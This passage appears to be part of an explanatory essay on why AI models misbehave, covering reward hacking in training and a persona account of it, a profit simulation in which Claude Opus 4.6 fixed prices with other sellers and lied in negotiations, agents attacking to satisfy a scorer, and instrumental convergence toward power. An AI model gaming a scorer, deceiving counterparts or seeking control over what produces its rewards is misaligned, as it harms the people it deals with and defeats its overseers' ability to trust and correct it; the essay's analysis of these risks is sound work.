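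The fix supports the persona account. Anthropic changed its instructions to ask Claude to cheat whenever it could, saying that this would help the company understand its training tasks. Cheating then no longer conflicted with Claude's self-image as good, and the wider bad behaviour stopped. If a growing drive for high scores or power had caused the trouble, permission to cheat should have made little difference.

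Models also do harmful things just to carry out instructions. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to run a business and make as much profit as possible. It chose dishonest means, agreeing with other sellers to fix prices and lying in negotiations to keep its costs down. In the Hugging Face attack, too, the agents were mainly trying to find out how to satisfy a scorer.

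These models pursued goals and would treat people badly to achieve them, which is enough for instrumental convergence to begin. But their goals ended with the test, so they had little use for lasting power. A model whose goal was to score well for the next thousand years would have a reason to control whatever produces the scores and anyone who might change it. Even that model would need to deal with only a few people and would have no reason to seek anyone's labour or admiration.

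Amodei observes that models stay coherent for longer as they become more capable, so the restraint from short-lived goals may weaken. A model with a bad persona would then also keep that persona for longer.
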